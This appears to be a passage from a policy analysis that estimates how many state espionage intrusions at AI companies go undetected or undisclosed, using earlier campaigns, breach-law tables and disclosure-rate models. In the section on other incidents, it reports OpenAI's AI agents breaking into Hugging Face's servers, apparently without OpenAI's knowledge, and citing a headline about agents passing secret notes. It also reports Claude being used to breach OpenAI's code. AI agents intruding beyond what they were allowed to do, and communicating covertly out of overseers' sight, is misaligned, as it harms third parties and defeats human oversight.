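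By 27 December 2024, the White House had also counted nine American victims of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against telecom companies, but officials did not name the ninth. They said the hackers had gained broad access to networks and could "geolocate millions of individuals" and record phone calls at will (Taipei Times (2024)). China called the accusations disinformation.

According to SecurityWeek, The Wall Street Journal had already named Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, citing people familiar with the matter. Tech Monitor reported that AT&T and Verizon first acknowledged the intrusions on 28 December, the day after the White House raised its count.

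Lyons counted three companies that had confirmed an intrusion: AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile. T-Mobile said that it was not one of the nine victims counted by the government and that it had stopped the attackers within days. Excluding T-Mobile, two of the nine victims, or 22%, had confirmed an intrusion. Including it as a tenth victim raises the rate to 30%. AT&T and Verizon spoke only after journalists had named them, so the rate might have been zero without the leak.

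The telecom companies do not seem to have used Item 1.05 to tell investors about Salt Typhoon in 2024. In Debevoise's review, the two companies that blamed a state and did not withdraw the claim both named Cozy Bear rather than Salt Typhoon. A telecom company could still have filed without saying who was responsible, or filed later. AT&T's July 2024 filing concerned a different theft of phone records.

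Both companies described the harm as limited. AT&T said the hackers had targeted "a small number of individuals of foreign intelligence interest" and that it had met its notification duties in cooperation with law enforcement (Fortune (2024)). Verizon said the hackers had also accessed a small percentage of other customers' call records, but that it did not believe they had exposed any financial information or Social Security numbers, according to CRN's *Verizon Says It Has ‘Contained The Cyber Incident’*. Those are the kinds of data that breach laws cover, but a spy could learn a lot from an official's call records without them.

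In February 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell was still demanding answers about Salt Typhoon from the chief executives of AT&T and Verizon, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. She said the companies had apparently stopped the security firm Mandiant from cooperating with her requests. AT&T, Verizon and Mandiant had not commented publicly on that claim when Total Telecom reported it. The same article cites an FBI report that Salt Typhoon had targeted more than 600 organizations in over 80 countries. Nobody has published how many of those organizations publicly disclosed being targeted, so the figure cannot be used to calculate a disclosure rate.

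### NXP: a theft of chip designs

A Chinese-linked group called Chimera was inside the network of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 to early 2020. It stole chip designs and other intellectual property, the kind of information that a spy might seek from an AI company. The hackers got in with logins from earlier data leaks, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*.

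NXP learned of the intrusion through an investigation into an attack on another company. The same hackers had also broken into the reservation systems of Transavia, a Dutch airline, in September 2019. Van Gerven explains in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years* that the security company Fox-IT noticed connections coming from NXP's network while investigating the Transavia case. If the group had not attacked the airline, NXP might not have learned of the theft.

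The Dutch newspaper NRC revealed the details in November 2023, more than three years after the intrusion ended. NXP then confirmed the theft of intellectual property and acknowledged that it had not notified the public, according to SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack*. But van Gerven notes that NXP had reported the breach in several annual reports, saying it expected no material effect on its operations. Whether NXP counts as a silent victim therefore depends on how much detail a disclosure must include.

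The delay also leaves historical data incomplete. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP*, an entry in a database of state-linked cyber operations, dates the report of the incident to November 2023. A researcher who used the database in 2022 to count thefts of chip designs would have missed one that had ended two years earlier.

### F5: a disclosure delayed by the government

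The networking company F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that hackers working for a state had entered its systems, including those for its best-selling product, BIG-IP. On 12 September, the Justice Department determined that delaying public disclosure was warranted. F5 reported the intrusion under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it.

The company reported that some of the stolen files held configuration details for a small percentage of its customers, and said it would contact those customers directly. This gave it a practical reason to disclose, because customers may need to protect themselves when an intruder steals information about equipment they rely on. They have no similar need when the stolen material is research they never use.

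By the end of December, investors had filed a class action against F5, according to Hagens Berman's *F5, Inc. (FFIV) Faces Securities Class Action Amid Cybersecurity Incident* (2025). Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents investors, has an interest in publicizing the suit. But other executives could easily conclude from F5's experience that disclosure leads to litigation, even when the government has approved the timing.

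### The companies' reasons for silence

The most common explanation for silence in these cases is that the spies took nothing material, which is sometimes plausible. One person familiar with Cloud Hopper told Stubbs and colleagues that some of the intruders behaved like "drunken burglars" who got lost and seemed to grab files at random. At Ericsson, they once went after product manuals, some of them already public. SKF, a Swedish manufacturer, said its investigation had not found that the hackers accessed any commercially sensitive information.

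Many Cloud Hopper victims did not know exactly what the hackers had stolen. At Ericsson, the intruders had altered logs and deleted files. A company in this position can truthfully say that it has no evidence of a serious loss, even if the loss was serious. Jacob Olcott, who led the congressional review behind the SEC's 2011 guidance, said after the 2014 indictment that investors should ask whether the companies had carried out a documented damage assessment. Such an assessment would at least show whether a company had looked for losses.

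Secrecy can also help defenders. Barry and Volz describe how, during Cloud Hopper, investigators put false entries in victims' calendars to suggest that technology executives would be away at a weekend retreat, so the hackers would think nobody had noticed them. The investigators then cut off the hackers' access outside their usual working hours. A public announcement a week earlier would have ruined the plan, though this justifies only delaying disclosure.

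Governments asked for silence less often than one might expect. F5 did have formal approval for its delay, and AT&T said it had worked with law enforcement on its notifications. But in Cloud Hopper, Stubbs and colleagues found that much of the campaign stayed secret "often at the urging of corporate victims", while US officials were pressing the providers to tell their clients more. The Trump administration had its own reasons for caution, and spent months debating what to reveal in the criminal case and how it might affect trade talks with China.

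### An estimated disclosure rate for espionage

The table includes companies that spoke only after someone else had exposed the campaign. It leaves out NXP and F5 because each is a single case, which is not enough to calculate a rate.

| Campaign | Victims counted | Victims that spoke | Disclosure rate | How others became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 21 (Google) to 34 (CNCF) | 2 or 3 | 6% to 14% | Stolen emails |
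| 2014 indictment, public companies only | 3 (prosecutors) | 0 or 1 | 0% to 33% | The indictment |
| Cloud Hopper | 21 to about 50 (journalists) | 1 | 2% to 5% | Press investigations |
| SolarWinds | About 100 companies (White House) | About 12 to 24 | 12% to 24% | Security researchers; most still unnamed in September 2021 |
| Salt Typhoon, US telecoms | 9 or 10 (White House, plus T-Mobile) | 2 or 3 | 22% to 30% | Press leaks; several still unnamed in December 2024 |

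Across the campaigns, 17 of 196 victims spoke publicly in the low estimate and 32 of 155 in the high estimate, or about 9% to 21%. SolarWinds accounts for more than half the victims in both totals. Weighting each campaign equally gives almost the same range, 8% to 21%.

This range could be too high because all five campaigns became public. Aurora is in the table only because Google announced it, and leaving Google out lowers its row to between 3% and 10%. If every victim of a campaign stayed silent and nobody leaked it, its disclosure rate would be zero and it could not appear in the table. Publicity also makes it easier for the remaining victims to speak.

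It could also be too low, because the denominator may include victims that never detected anything. Google's count and the 2014 indictment may also include targets that the hackers failed to breach.

A simple adjustment shows how much these errors matter. Let r be the share of counted victims that spoke, a the share of counted victims that knew of their intrusion, and h the share of all detected espionage intrusions that belonged to campaigns the public eventually heard about. If no victim of a hidden campaign spoke, then

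s = r × h / a

If every counted victim knew of the intrusion, but half of all detected intrusions belonged to hidden campaigns, the disclosure rate would fall from 9% to 21% to about 5% to 10%. If there were no hidden campaigns, but only half of the counted victims knew, the rate would rise to about 18% to 42%. Nobody has measured either share, so the cases are consistent with a disclosure rate from about 5% to 40%.

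The lower part of that range is more likely for a quiet theft of research from a single company. AT&T and Verizon confirmed intrusions that journalists had already reported, and Intel mentioned its incident after Google had described a similar one. A company faces much less pressure to speak when it is the only known victim and no journalist has named it. Four of the five campaigns came before the SEC's 2023 rule, which may have raised the rate somewhat for public companies.

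## What is known of intrusions at AI companies

In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, which learned of the theft from The New York Times in July 2024. As in the invented case, the intruder took research but no customer data, and disrupted nothing.

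An intrusion like this involves an outsider breaking into an AI company's systems. Misuse of its chatbot, copying of a model through its outputs, and theft by an employee can also harm the company, but they don't involve such a break-in.

### OpenAI's 2023 breach

The intruder read an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the Times article, attributes this account to two unnamed people familiar with the incident. The Times did not report how OpenAI found out about the intrusion or how much the intruder copied.

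OpenAI executives told employees about the hack at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a reprint in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that they also told the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

The two people told the Times that the executives decided against a public announcement because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They said the executives did not consider the breach a threat to national security because the executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* presents these reasons as the company's own claims, but the Times article attributes them only to the unnamed sources.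 OpenAI's published reply was about a former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, and not about its decision to stay silent.

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on preventing future AI systems from causing serious harm. After the breach, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The Times did not report that he had also asked for a public announcement.

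OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report that the company had accused him of leaking to journalists. Aschenbrenner had alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the Times described it in detail.

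The executives' point about customer data explains why breach laws probably did not apply, but it has little bearing on how valuable the research was. Their belief that the intruder was a private individual is harder to assess. The FBI might have recognized the intruder from another case, but OpenAI did not ask. Even a private individual could have sold the material to a government.

In their defense, others in the industry also thought the stakes were low at the time. In June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that someone else having the company's latest technology would probably not do society great harm. Two years later, the US government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models worldwide, according to the company's stock-market filing, cited in *The China Clause* (Zhou 2026). Executives who discovered a similar theft now would find it harder to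 assume that it did not affect national security.

### Whether any law required OpenAI to report it

The table shows whether the main disclosure and reporting duties applied to the 2023 breach at the time, and whether they would have applied if the same breach had happened in December 2026.

| Duty | In early 2023 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, Item 1.05 | Not in force | Only if OpenAI has registered its securities and the theft is material |
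| State breach laws | Only if the messages contained the listed kinds of personal data | The same |
| GDPR | Probably no more than an internal record | The same |
| NIS2, trade-secret test | Not in force | A confidential report, if OpenAI counts as a cloud provider |
| US defense contracts | Only if the breach affected covered defense information or systems holding it | The same |
| CIRCIA | Not in force | Final rule still pending in November 2026 |
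| California's SB 53 | Not in force | No, because nobody took model weights and nobody was hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not in force | Not in force until January 2027, and would not apply even then |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Not in force | Probably not, because the breach did not involve a model |

OpenAI therefore probably complied with the law when it told nobody outside the company. The main change since then is NIS2, which might require a company to report such a breach to a European authority. The authority would not have to publish the report, so the public could still learn of the breach only from the press.

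Even a stricter AI law might not have covered the OpenAI breach. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition of "critical safety incident" that includes any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights. The definition does not require that anyone be hurt, so it would close the largest gap in the state laws. But the intruder copied employees' discussions and did not reach the weights.

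### Other incidents at AI developers and their suppliers

The clearest state intrusions in this industry were at Microsoft, which develops AI and is a major backer of OpenAI. In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used the company's systems to attack federal government networks, according to The Star. The US State Department had discovered the attacks in June 2023 and alerted Microsoft, which announced them in July. In January 2024, Microsoft found that the Russian group Cozy Bear had been reading the email of some senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft told investors a week later under Item 1.05.

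In October 2024, OpenAI said publicly that a suspected Chinese hacking group called SweetSpecter had sent its employees emails carrying malware. OpenAI said its defenses had kept the emails out of employees' work accounts, so the attempted intrusion failed.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications for other developers, announced on 31 May 2024 that it had detected unauthorized access to its Spaces service. It suspected that someone had read secret keys customers had stored there. Customers needed to know so that they could replace the keys.

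In November 2025, an intruder copied data about OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel, a company that analyzed website traffic for OpenAI. The data included names and email addresses but no passwords or conversations with ChatGPT. Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day. By contrast, OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 theft of research but had still not announced it publicly more than a year later.

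In 2026, Hugging Face was also the victim of the intrusion by OpenAI's AI agents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that the agents entered its servers on 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI seems not to have known that its agents had attacked another company until the disclosure. OpenAI staff gave more details at a security conference on 5 August, including about an earlier security incident inside OpenAI on 4 July.

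Anthropic described a less clear case in an August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an access path to some Anthropic models had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the exposed models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, running without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and reported that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. The case counts as an intrusion only if someone used the path without permission.

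The following month, researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, said they had used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's internal code repository. They then reported the flaws to OpenAI, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* says there were three hackers, and International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) calls their work security testing. If OpenAI had permitted such testing, the access was not an intrusion. It is still evidence that a small team could reach private code at a leading developer, and a spy with the same access would have had no reason to report it.

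The final column in the table covers only duties to tell the public, not duties to tell a regulator or the affected customers.

| Incident | Who detected it | How it became public | Timing | Did a rule require public disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Not reported | The New York Times | Staff told April 2023, public July 2024: about 15 months | Probably not |
| Microsoft, Chinese hackers, 2023 | A customer, the State Department | Microsoft announced it | June to July 2023: about a month | No; Item 1.05 was not yet in force |
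| Microsoft, Russian hackers, 2023 to 2024 | Microsoft | Filing under Item 1.05 | 12 to 19 January 2024: 7 days | Only if material |
| Hugging Face's Spaces, 2024 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it | Days | Probably not |
| Phishing of OpenAI staff, 2024 (failed attempt) | OpenAI, after a tip | OpenAI's threat report | Public October 2024 | No |
| OpenAI's customers, through Mixpanel, 2025 | Mixpanel | OpenAI and Mixpanel announced it | 9 to 26 November 2025: 17 days | Probably not |
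| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it | Entry on 9 July, public on 16 July: 7 days | Not under SB 53, according to California |
| Access path to Anthropic's models, 2026 | Not reported | Anthropic's risk report | Public August 2026, after several weeks of exposure | Probably not |
| OpenAI's code repository, 2026 (security test) | The testers told OpenAI | The testers described it | Public September 2026 | Probably not |

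This list omits, among other things, the wave of attacks on AI software suppliers that the Center for AI Safety described, which could have given intruders a way into many companies at once. The list also cannot be used to calculate a disclosure rate, because every incident on it is public.

Most of the companies' announcements concerned either customers who needed to protect themselves or an attack that the company had stopped or contained. The 2023 breach at OpenAI fit neither description, and it is the only case in the table that the press exposed after the company had decided not to disclose it publicly. One case cannot establish a pattern, but this one is consistent with the incentives that companies face when a thief takes only research.

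### How ownership affects disclosure

OpenAI was privately held in 2023, so the SEC rule would not have covered its breach even if the rule had been in force. Under the current rule, the same theft of messages might lead to a public filing if OpenAI were listed or owned by a listed company.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has moved from one position toward another. It was once a separate private company, but it now belongs to SpaceX, which sought a stock-market listing in 2026. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the unit containing xAI and the social network X had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace it would bring in about $3.3 billion a year, compared with $18.67 billion for all of SpaceX in 2025.

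SpaceX wanted a valuation of $1.75 trillion. A theft that cost it $10 billion would destroy less than 0.6% of that value, so its executives might call the loss immaterial. But Axios notes that the valuation depends heavily on expected growth. If investors expect much of that growth to come from AI, stolen training methods could matter more to them than the AI unit's current revenue suggests.

Anthropic is also very large, with a valuation of $965 billion (PitchBook, 2026). Nearly all of that value depends on its models, so if it were listed, it would have a weaker case than SpaceX for treating the theft of its best research as immaterial.

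A company preparing to go public is not subject to the four-day rule for material incidents until its registration takes effect. It must still describe its material risks in a registration statement, Form S-1, and can be liable if the statement is misleading. An executive who learns of a serious intrusion during this period must therefore ask whether omitting it would make the risk section misleading. Under both rules, the company could leave out an intrusion that it dealt with years earlier and that no longer matters to investors.

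### What stock-market filings say about past intrusions

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement, says that nation-states, state-sponsored groups, organized threat networks and corporate spies make sustained efforts to disrupt or gain access to computer systems, and "in some cases succeed". It says such incidents have disrupted or degraded SpaceX's operations, and lists source code and model weights among the valuable property at risk.

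SpaceX's risk factor is more candid than a warning that an attack might happen, but its wording is broad enough to cover either access or disruption, to SpaceX's own systems or those of other companies it uses. The statement would be true if a foreign government had copied Grok's weights or if criminals had briefly shut down a supplier's website. Because it names no incident, date or attacker, a reader cannot use it to add a case of espionage to the public count (K).

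Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing to the SEC on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and filed publicly on 26 October. The public version contains 93 pages of risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Zhou reports that Anthropic describes model weights in the filing as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. The filing also describes the 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude, but that was misuse of Anthropic's product, not an intrusion into its systems.

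Anthropic also told investors that it had voluntarily reported breaches of export rules and that outsiders had got around its controls. These were not necessarily intrusions either. Companies usually make such reports to the government in private, but a prospectus can at least reveal that they exist.

PitchBook reports that OpenAI has also submitted a confidential S-1. Outsiders cannot read anything the filing contains about the 2023 breach or any later one until the company files publicly. It must do so at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It must also publish its earlier drafts. Researchers could then compare the versions to see whether the company changed its account of past intrusions during the SEC's review.

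An SEC filing that mentions no specific intrusion is weak evidence that none took place. *Whose Risks Count* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies, along with 9,001 incidents from public databases in which AI systems had caused harm. For 1,901 of the incidents, there were filings from both before and after. The companies reported fewer than 2% of these incidents in their filings, and revised their risk warnings to reflect a specific incident in about 1% of cases.

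The study covers incidents such as chatbots giving harmful answers more than break-ins at AI companies, so its percentages don't measure how often companies disclose espionage. But companies rarely mentioned these incidents even though all of them were already in public databases. They have even less reason to mention an intrusion that outsiders have never heard of.

Allmendinger and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that companies that gave cybersecurity warnings used to be more likely to suffer breaches later. That link weakened after the SEC's 2011 guidance, when companies began to include the warnings regardless of their exposure. Statements in the AI companies' filings that spies want their model weights may therefore give investors little evidence of whether spies have tried to take them.

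### What insiders and officials have said

SpaceX's statement is vague, but it deserves more weight than most claims about undisclosed incidents because the company knows its own history and could be liable for misleading investors. Most other people who have suggested that AI companies suffer more intrusions than the public knows about could see only part of the problem or were repeating someone else's suspicions.

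William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that there had been long periods when security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal the company's most advanced models. He did not say that anyone had done so. An outsider with one of those engineers' logins might also have been able to steal the models.

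Aschenbrenner knew of one incident before the public did, and the Times later confirmed it. That makes him a credible witness about the breach, though his dispute with OpenAI gave him a reason to emphasize its failings. He also warned about what Chinese spies could do if they got in, but he did not report that they had.

At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some valuable AI secrets amount to a few lines of code, that he was sure people were trying to steal them, and that they might be succeeding. Amodei is in a position to know about intrusions that Anthropic has detected, but he was speaking about the industry and did not describe a specific case. He was also arguing for more government help in protecting AI companies. His statement is better evidence that he expected theft than that he knew of a particular instance.

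An unnamed consultant said that most recipients of the SEC's SolarWinds letters had suffered unreported breaches. The consultant may have had the broadest direct knowledge of detected but undisclosed intrusions, but did not single out AI developers.

Albergotti's secondhand report that a China-linked group may have accessed Anthropic's Mythos model is much weaker evidence. Zhou's account of Anthropic's filing confirms that the government restricted exports of Mythos 5 and another model in June 2026, but not that the group had access. The group could also have accessed the model through an account, without breaking into Anthropic's network or copying the weights.

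In February 2026, Google's threat analysts said they had seen no direct attacks by such groups on frontier models or generative AI products. This is some evidence in the other direction, but it does not cover a spy who read a research forum through an engineer's account, since that would not be an attack on a model or a product.

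## Undisclosed or undetected: dividing the hidden incidents

Suppose the public record contains one case of a state's spies breaking into an AI company to steal research, and that 8% of such intrusions become public, so the detection rate times the disclosure rate (d × s) is 0.08. The relation K = N × d × s then implies 1 / 0.08 = 12.5 intrusions, of which 11.5 are hidden. We can't tell from this how many of the hidden intrusions were undetected and how many were detected but undisclosed, because many pairs of rates multiply to 0.08. The table compares two such pairs.

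| | d = 0.8, s = 0.1 | d = 0.1, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All intrusions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Detected | 10 | 1.25 |
| Public | 1 | 1 |
| Detected but undisclosed | 9 | 0.25 |
| Undetected | 2.5 | 11.25 |

The public would see the same single case in both columns. In the first, companies know about most of the hidden intrusions, and a stricter disclosure law could reveal them. In the second, companies have almost nothing left to disclose, so only better detection would help.

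These numbers are illustrations, and a single case is a poor basis for estimating even the total number of intrusions. If each intrusion has an independent 8% chance of becoming public, one public case is compatible with anything from 1 to 67 intrusions at the 95% confidence level, and no public cases would be compatible with up to 44. The true uncertainty is greater, because spies often attack several companies in one campaign and those intrusions tend to become public together.

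### The share that silence explains

Out of N intrusions, victims detect N × d and keep N × d × (1 − s) of those to themselves. The number hidden for either reason is N × (1 − d × s). Dividing the first of these hidden groups by the total removes N:

undisclosed share of hidden intrusions = d(1 − s) / (1 − ds)

For the first column above, this gives 0.72 / 0.92, or 78%. For the second, it gives 0.02 / 0.92, or 2%.

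Silence explains more of the gap than failed detection when the undisclosed intrusions outnumber the undetected ones, that is, when d(1 − s) is greater than 1 − d. Rearranging gives the condition:

d > 1 / (2 − s)

If companies disclose almost nothing, s is close to zero and the threshold is about one half. A higher disclosure rate raises the threshold. Intrusions that victims detect but don't disclose can therefore make up most of the hidden total only if victims detect more than half of all intrusions, because companies can't conceal intrusions they don't know about.

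The next table gives the undisclosed share for several values of the two rates.

| Detection rate (d) | s = 5% | s = 10% | s = 20% | s = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| 30% | 29% | 28% | 26% | 20% |
| 50% | 49% | 47% | 44% | 38% |
| 60% | 59% | 57% | 55% | 47% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% | 76% | 71% |

The share of hidden incidents that went undetected depends far more on the detection rate than on the disclosure rate. Raising disclosure from 5% to 40% changes that share by at most 12 percentage points, while raising detection from 10% to 80% changes it by at least about 65.

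### How often victims detect spies

The espionage campaigns with counted victims are consistent with victims disclosing about 5% to 40% of the intrusions they detect. Across that range, the detection rate above which undisclosed intrusions outnumber undetected ones varies only from 51% to 63%. Which group is larger therefore depends mostly on whether victims detect more than about half of the spies who break in.

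No direct measurement exists of how many hidden intrusions went undetected and how many were detected but not disclosed, but Mandiant records who first noticed each intrusion it investigates. In 2025, victims found about 60% of these intrusions themselves and learned of 40% from outsiders, excluding cases in which the attacker told the victim. According to the full edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), organizations found 6% of intrusions themselves in 2011, 62% in 2017 and 37% in 2022. These figures cover all kinds of intrusion, and victims of espionage may well find a smaller share themselves.

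Every intrusion in Mandiant's files is one that somebody eventually found, so the 60% is not a detection rate. Suppose spies carry out 100 intrusions, victims find 48 themselves, and outsiders tell them about 32 more. The split is 60 to 40, and the detection rate is 80%. If victims instead find 6 and outsiders tell them about 4, Mandiant's investigators would see the same split, but the detection rate would be 10%.

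The 60% figure therefore overstates how well victims' own monitoring works, because counting undiscovered intrusions can only lower it. Warnings from outsiders also count toward d, so 60% isn't a strict ceiling on d, but it is a fairly generous estimate for a careful spy.

Dwell times suggest a lower figure for a quick theft. The median for Mandiant's espionage cases was 122 days. Assume that a spy runs the same risk of discovery every day, and that this risk is high enough for victims to catch half of all spies within 122 days if the spies stay that long. The chance of catching one who stays for t days is then

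1 − 2^(−t/122)

This comes to 11% for a spy who stays three weeks, like the one in the invented case, and 29% for one who stays 60 days. The real daily risk of detection is probably lower, because the median leaves out spies who finished and left before anyone noticed. But a company may find traces after a spy has gone, or an outsider may find the stolen files.

A working range for d might then be 10% to 60%. Combined with a disclosure rate of 5% to 40%, this means that intrusions that were detected but not disclosed make up between 6% and 59% of hidden espionage. Undetected intrusions outnumber them across most of that range, but not at the top. Each public case represents between 4 and 200 intrusions.

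With a disclosure rate of 10%, d must exceed 53% for undisclosed incidents to outnumber undetected ones. Under Mandiant's 60-to-40 split, victims' own monitoring would then have to be first to find about 32% of all espionage intrusions, and outsiders would have to find another 21% and notify the victims. That is a lot to expect from outsiders when a spy has robbed only one company, since there may be no other victim whose investigation could expose the intrusion.

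### Measuring detection with a second list

A second, independent list of intrusions would allow a direct estimate based on the overlap between the two lists. Meurs and colleagues used this method, called capture-recapture, for Dutch ransomware. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that the simplest version assumes every case is equally easy to find.

For espionage, one list would hold the intrusions that victims had detected, and the other might come from a spying group's own server. Suppose a government seizes a server that lists 20 companies the group broke into, and 6 of them had already detected the intrusion. The estimated detection rate would be 30%.

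Mandiant's figures lack this overlap because they show only who noticed an intrusion first, not whether the other party would have found it too. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers methods for when inspectors miss some defects and nobody recorded which ones were found by both. It also explains why knowing the overlap should make the estimates more precise.

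The assumption that every case is equally easy to find is a serious weakness here. A government is most likely to seize the servers of careless groups, whose victims are also most likely to have noticed them. This would make the overlap too large and the estimated detection rate too high.

### Cases that complicate the division

An undisclosed intrusion can become public years later. OpenAI's 2023 breach became public about 15 months after the company told its staff, and the theft at NXP became public more than three years after it ended. Suppose victims detect half of all espionage intrusions, and 30% of those detected eventually become public, but only 10% do so within a year. One public case from the past year would then imply about 20 intrusions. An analyst who used the 30% rate instead would underestimate the total at about 7. This mistake is easy to make with AI companies because many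 of the intrusions in question would be recent.

Late detection adds to the delay. About 12% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had gone unnoticed for more than six months.

A government may also know about an intrusion that the victim has missed, and it might keep quiet because a warning could expose its source. Under the definitions used here, such an intrusion is undetected, even though the government's silence is keeping it hidden. Suppose victims detect 30 of 100 intrusions and disclose 3, while governments know about 14 of the other 70. Of the 97 hidden intrusions, companies are silent about 27, governments are silent about 14, and only the spies know about 56. Companies' silence accounts for 28% of the hidden total, and adding governments' silence raises the share to 42%. A law that required companies to disclose more would not reveal the 14, because the companies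 don't know about them.

Other intrusions are public, but nobody has recognized them as espionage. Suppose spies break into AI companies 20 times, and the victims detect 10 of the intrusions and disclose 2, but only one announcement identifies a state. A researcher who counts only that case and applies the correct values of d and s will estimate 10 intrusions, half the true number. The researcher would also count the other disclosed intrusion as hidden, even though it is public.

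Differences in skill between attackers may distort the record of known intrusions most. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings (Kutscher, 2026), describes espionage groups that break into routers and other network equipment that can't run standard monitoring tools. The groups can capture passwords and sensitive data passing through this equipment without touching an employee's computer. The equipment has little storage, so investigators may find few traces afterward.

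Suppose less skilled groups carry out 50 intrusions and highly skilled groups carry out another 50. Victims detect 80% of the intrusions by less skilled groups and 10% of those by highly skilled groups, and disclose 10% of the intrusions they detect in each category.

| | Less skilled | Highly skilled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Public | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Detected but undisclosed | 36 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
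| Undetected | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Undisclosed share of hidden | 78% | 9% | 42% |

Less skilled groups account for eight of every nine public cases, although the most skilled groups are equally active. Victims detected most of the hidden intrusions by less skilled groups but did not disclose them. They detected very few of the hidden intrusions by the most skilled groups, so the overall figure of 42% describes neither kind of group well.

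To correct for uneven reporting, *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) gives more weight to recorded crimes that the police were less likely to hear about. If they hear about one in five crimes of a given kind, each recorded one counts as five. The method needs an estimate of that likelihood, which surveys of crime victims can help provide. But companies surveyed about intrusions can't report the ones they never detected.

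### The case for mostly silence

Leading AI companies have more reason and more resources than most companies to look for spies, so their detection rate could be well above average. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch for internal risks. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Staff with these backgrounds may also make it easier for governments to warn the companies.

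Once a company has detected a theft of research, it has few legal duties to disclose it and several reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI's 2023 breach shows that a leading developer can know about such a theft and say nothing in public. High-tech companies accounted for 17% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, more than any other industry. Mandiant removes details that could identify its clients, so its statistics may include an unknown number of detected intrusions at technology companies whose names were never made public.

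Companies are less likely to be hiding a large number of detected intrusions, because some would probably have leaked. Employees, board members, lawyers and investigators may all know about one, and any of them might talk. Suppose, as a guess, that each concealed theft has a one-in-four chance of reaching the press within a few years. If companies were hiding nine thefts, there would be a 30% chance that no more than one had leaked. If they were hiding 30, the chance would be about 0.2%. The press has revealed only one concealed theft of research at a leading AI developer in any detail, which fits a handful of hidden cases much better than dozens.

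### The case for mostly blindness

The best spies often evade the tools companies use to detect them. In the BRICKSTORM cases, the malware often survived restarts and attempts to remove it. An AI company might monitor its engineers' laptops very well and still miss someone reading traffic on a router.

Insiders have also described weak defenses. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found AI laboratories were not secure enough to stop a state from stealing model weights. In the report, a former OpenAI researcher described two vulnerabilities that would have allowed such a theft. Colleagues had discussed one of them on the company's internal Slack, but the company had not fixed it. This is evidence that a state could have got in, but it does not show that any state did.

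The law gives companies little reason to search harder for intrusions, and penalties that apply only to companies that know of an intrusion may even discourage them from looking. A failure to detect intrusions also easily explains the lack of leaks, because nobody has to keep an undetected intrusion secret.

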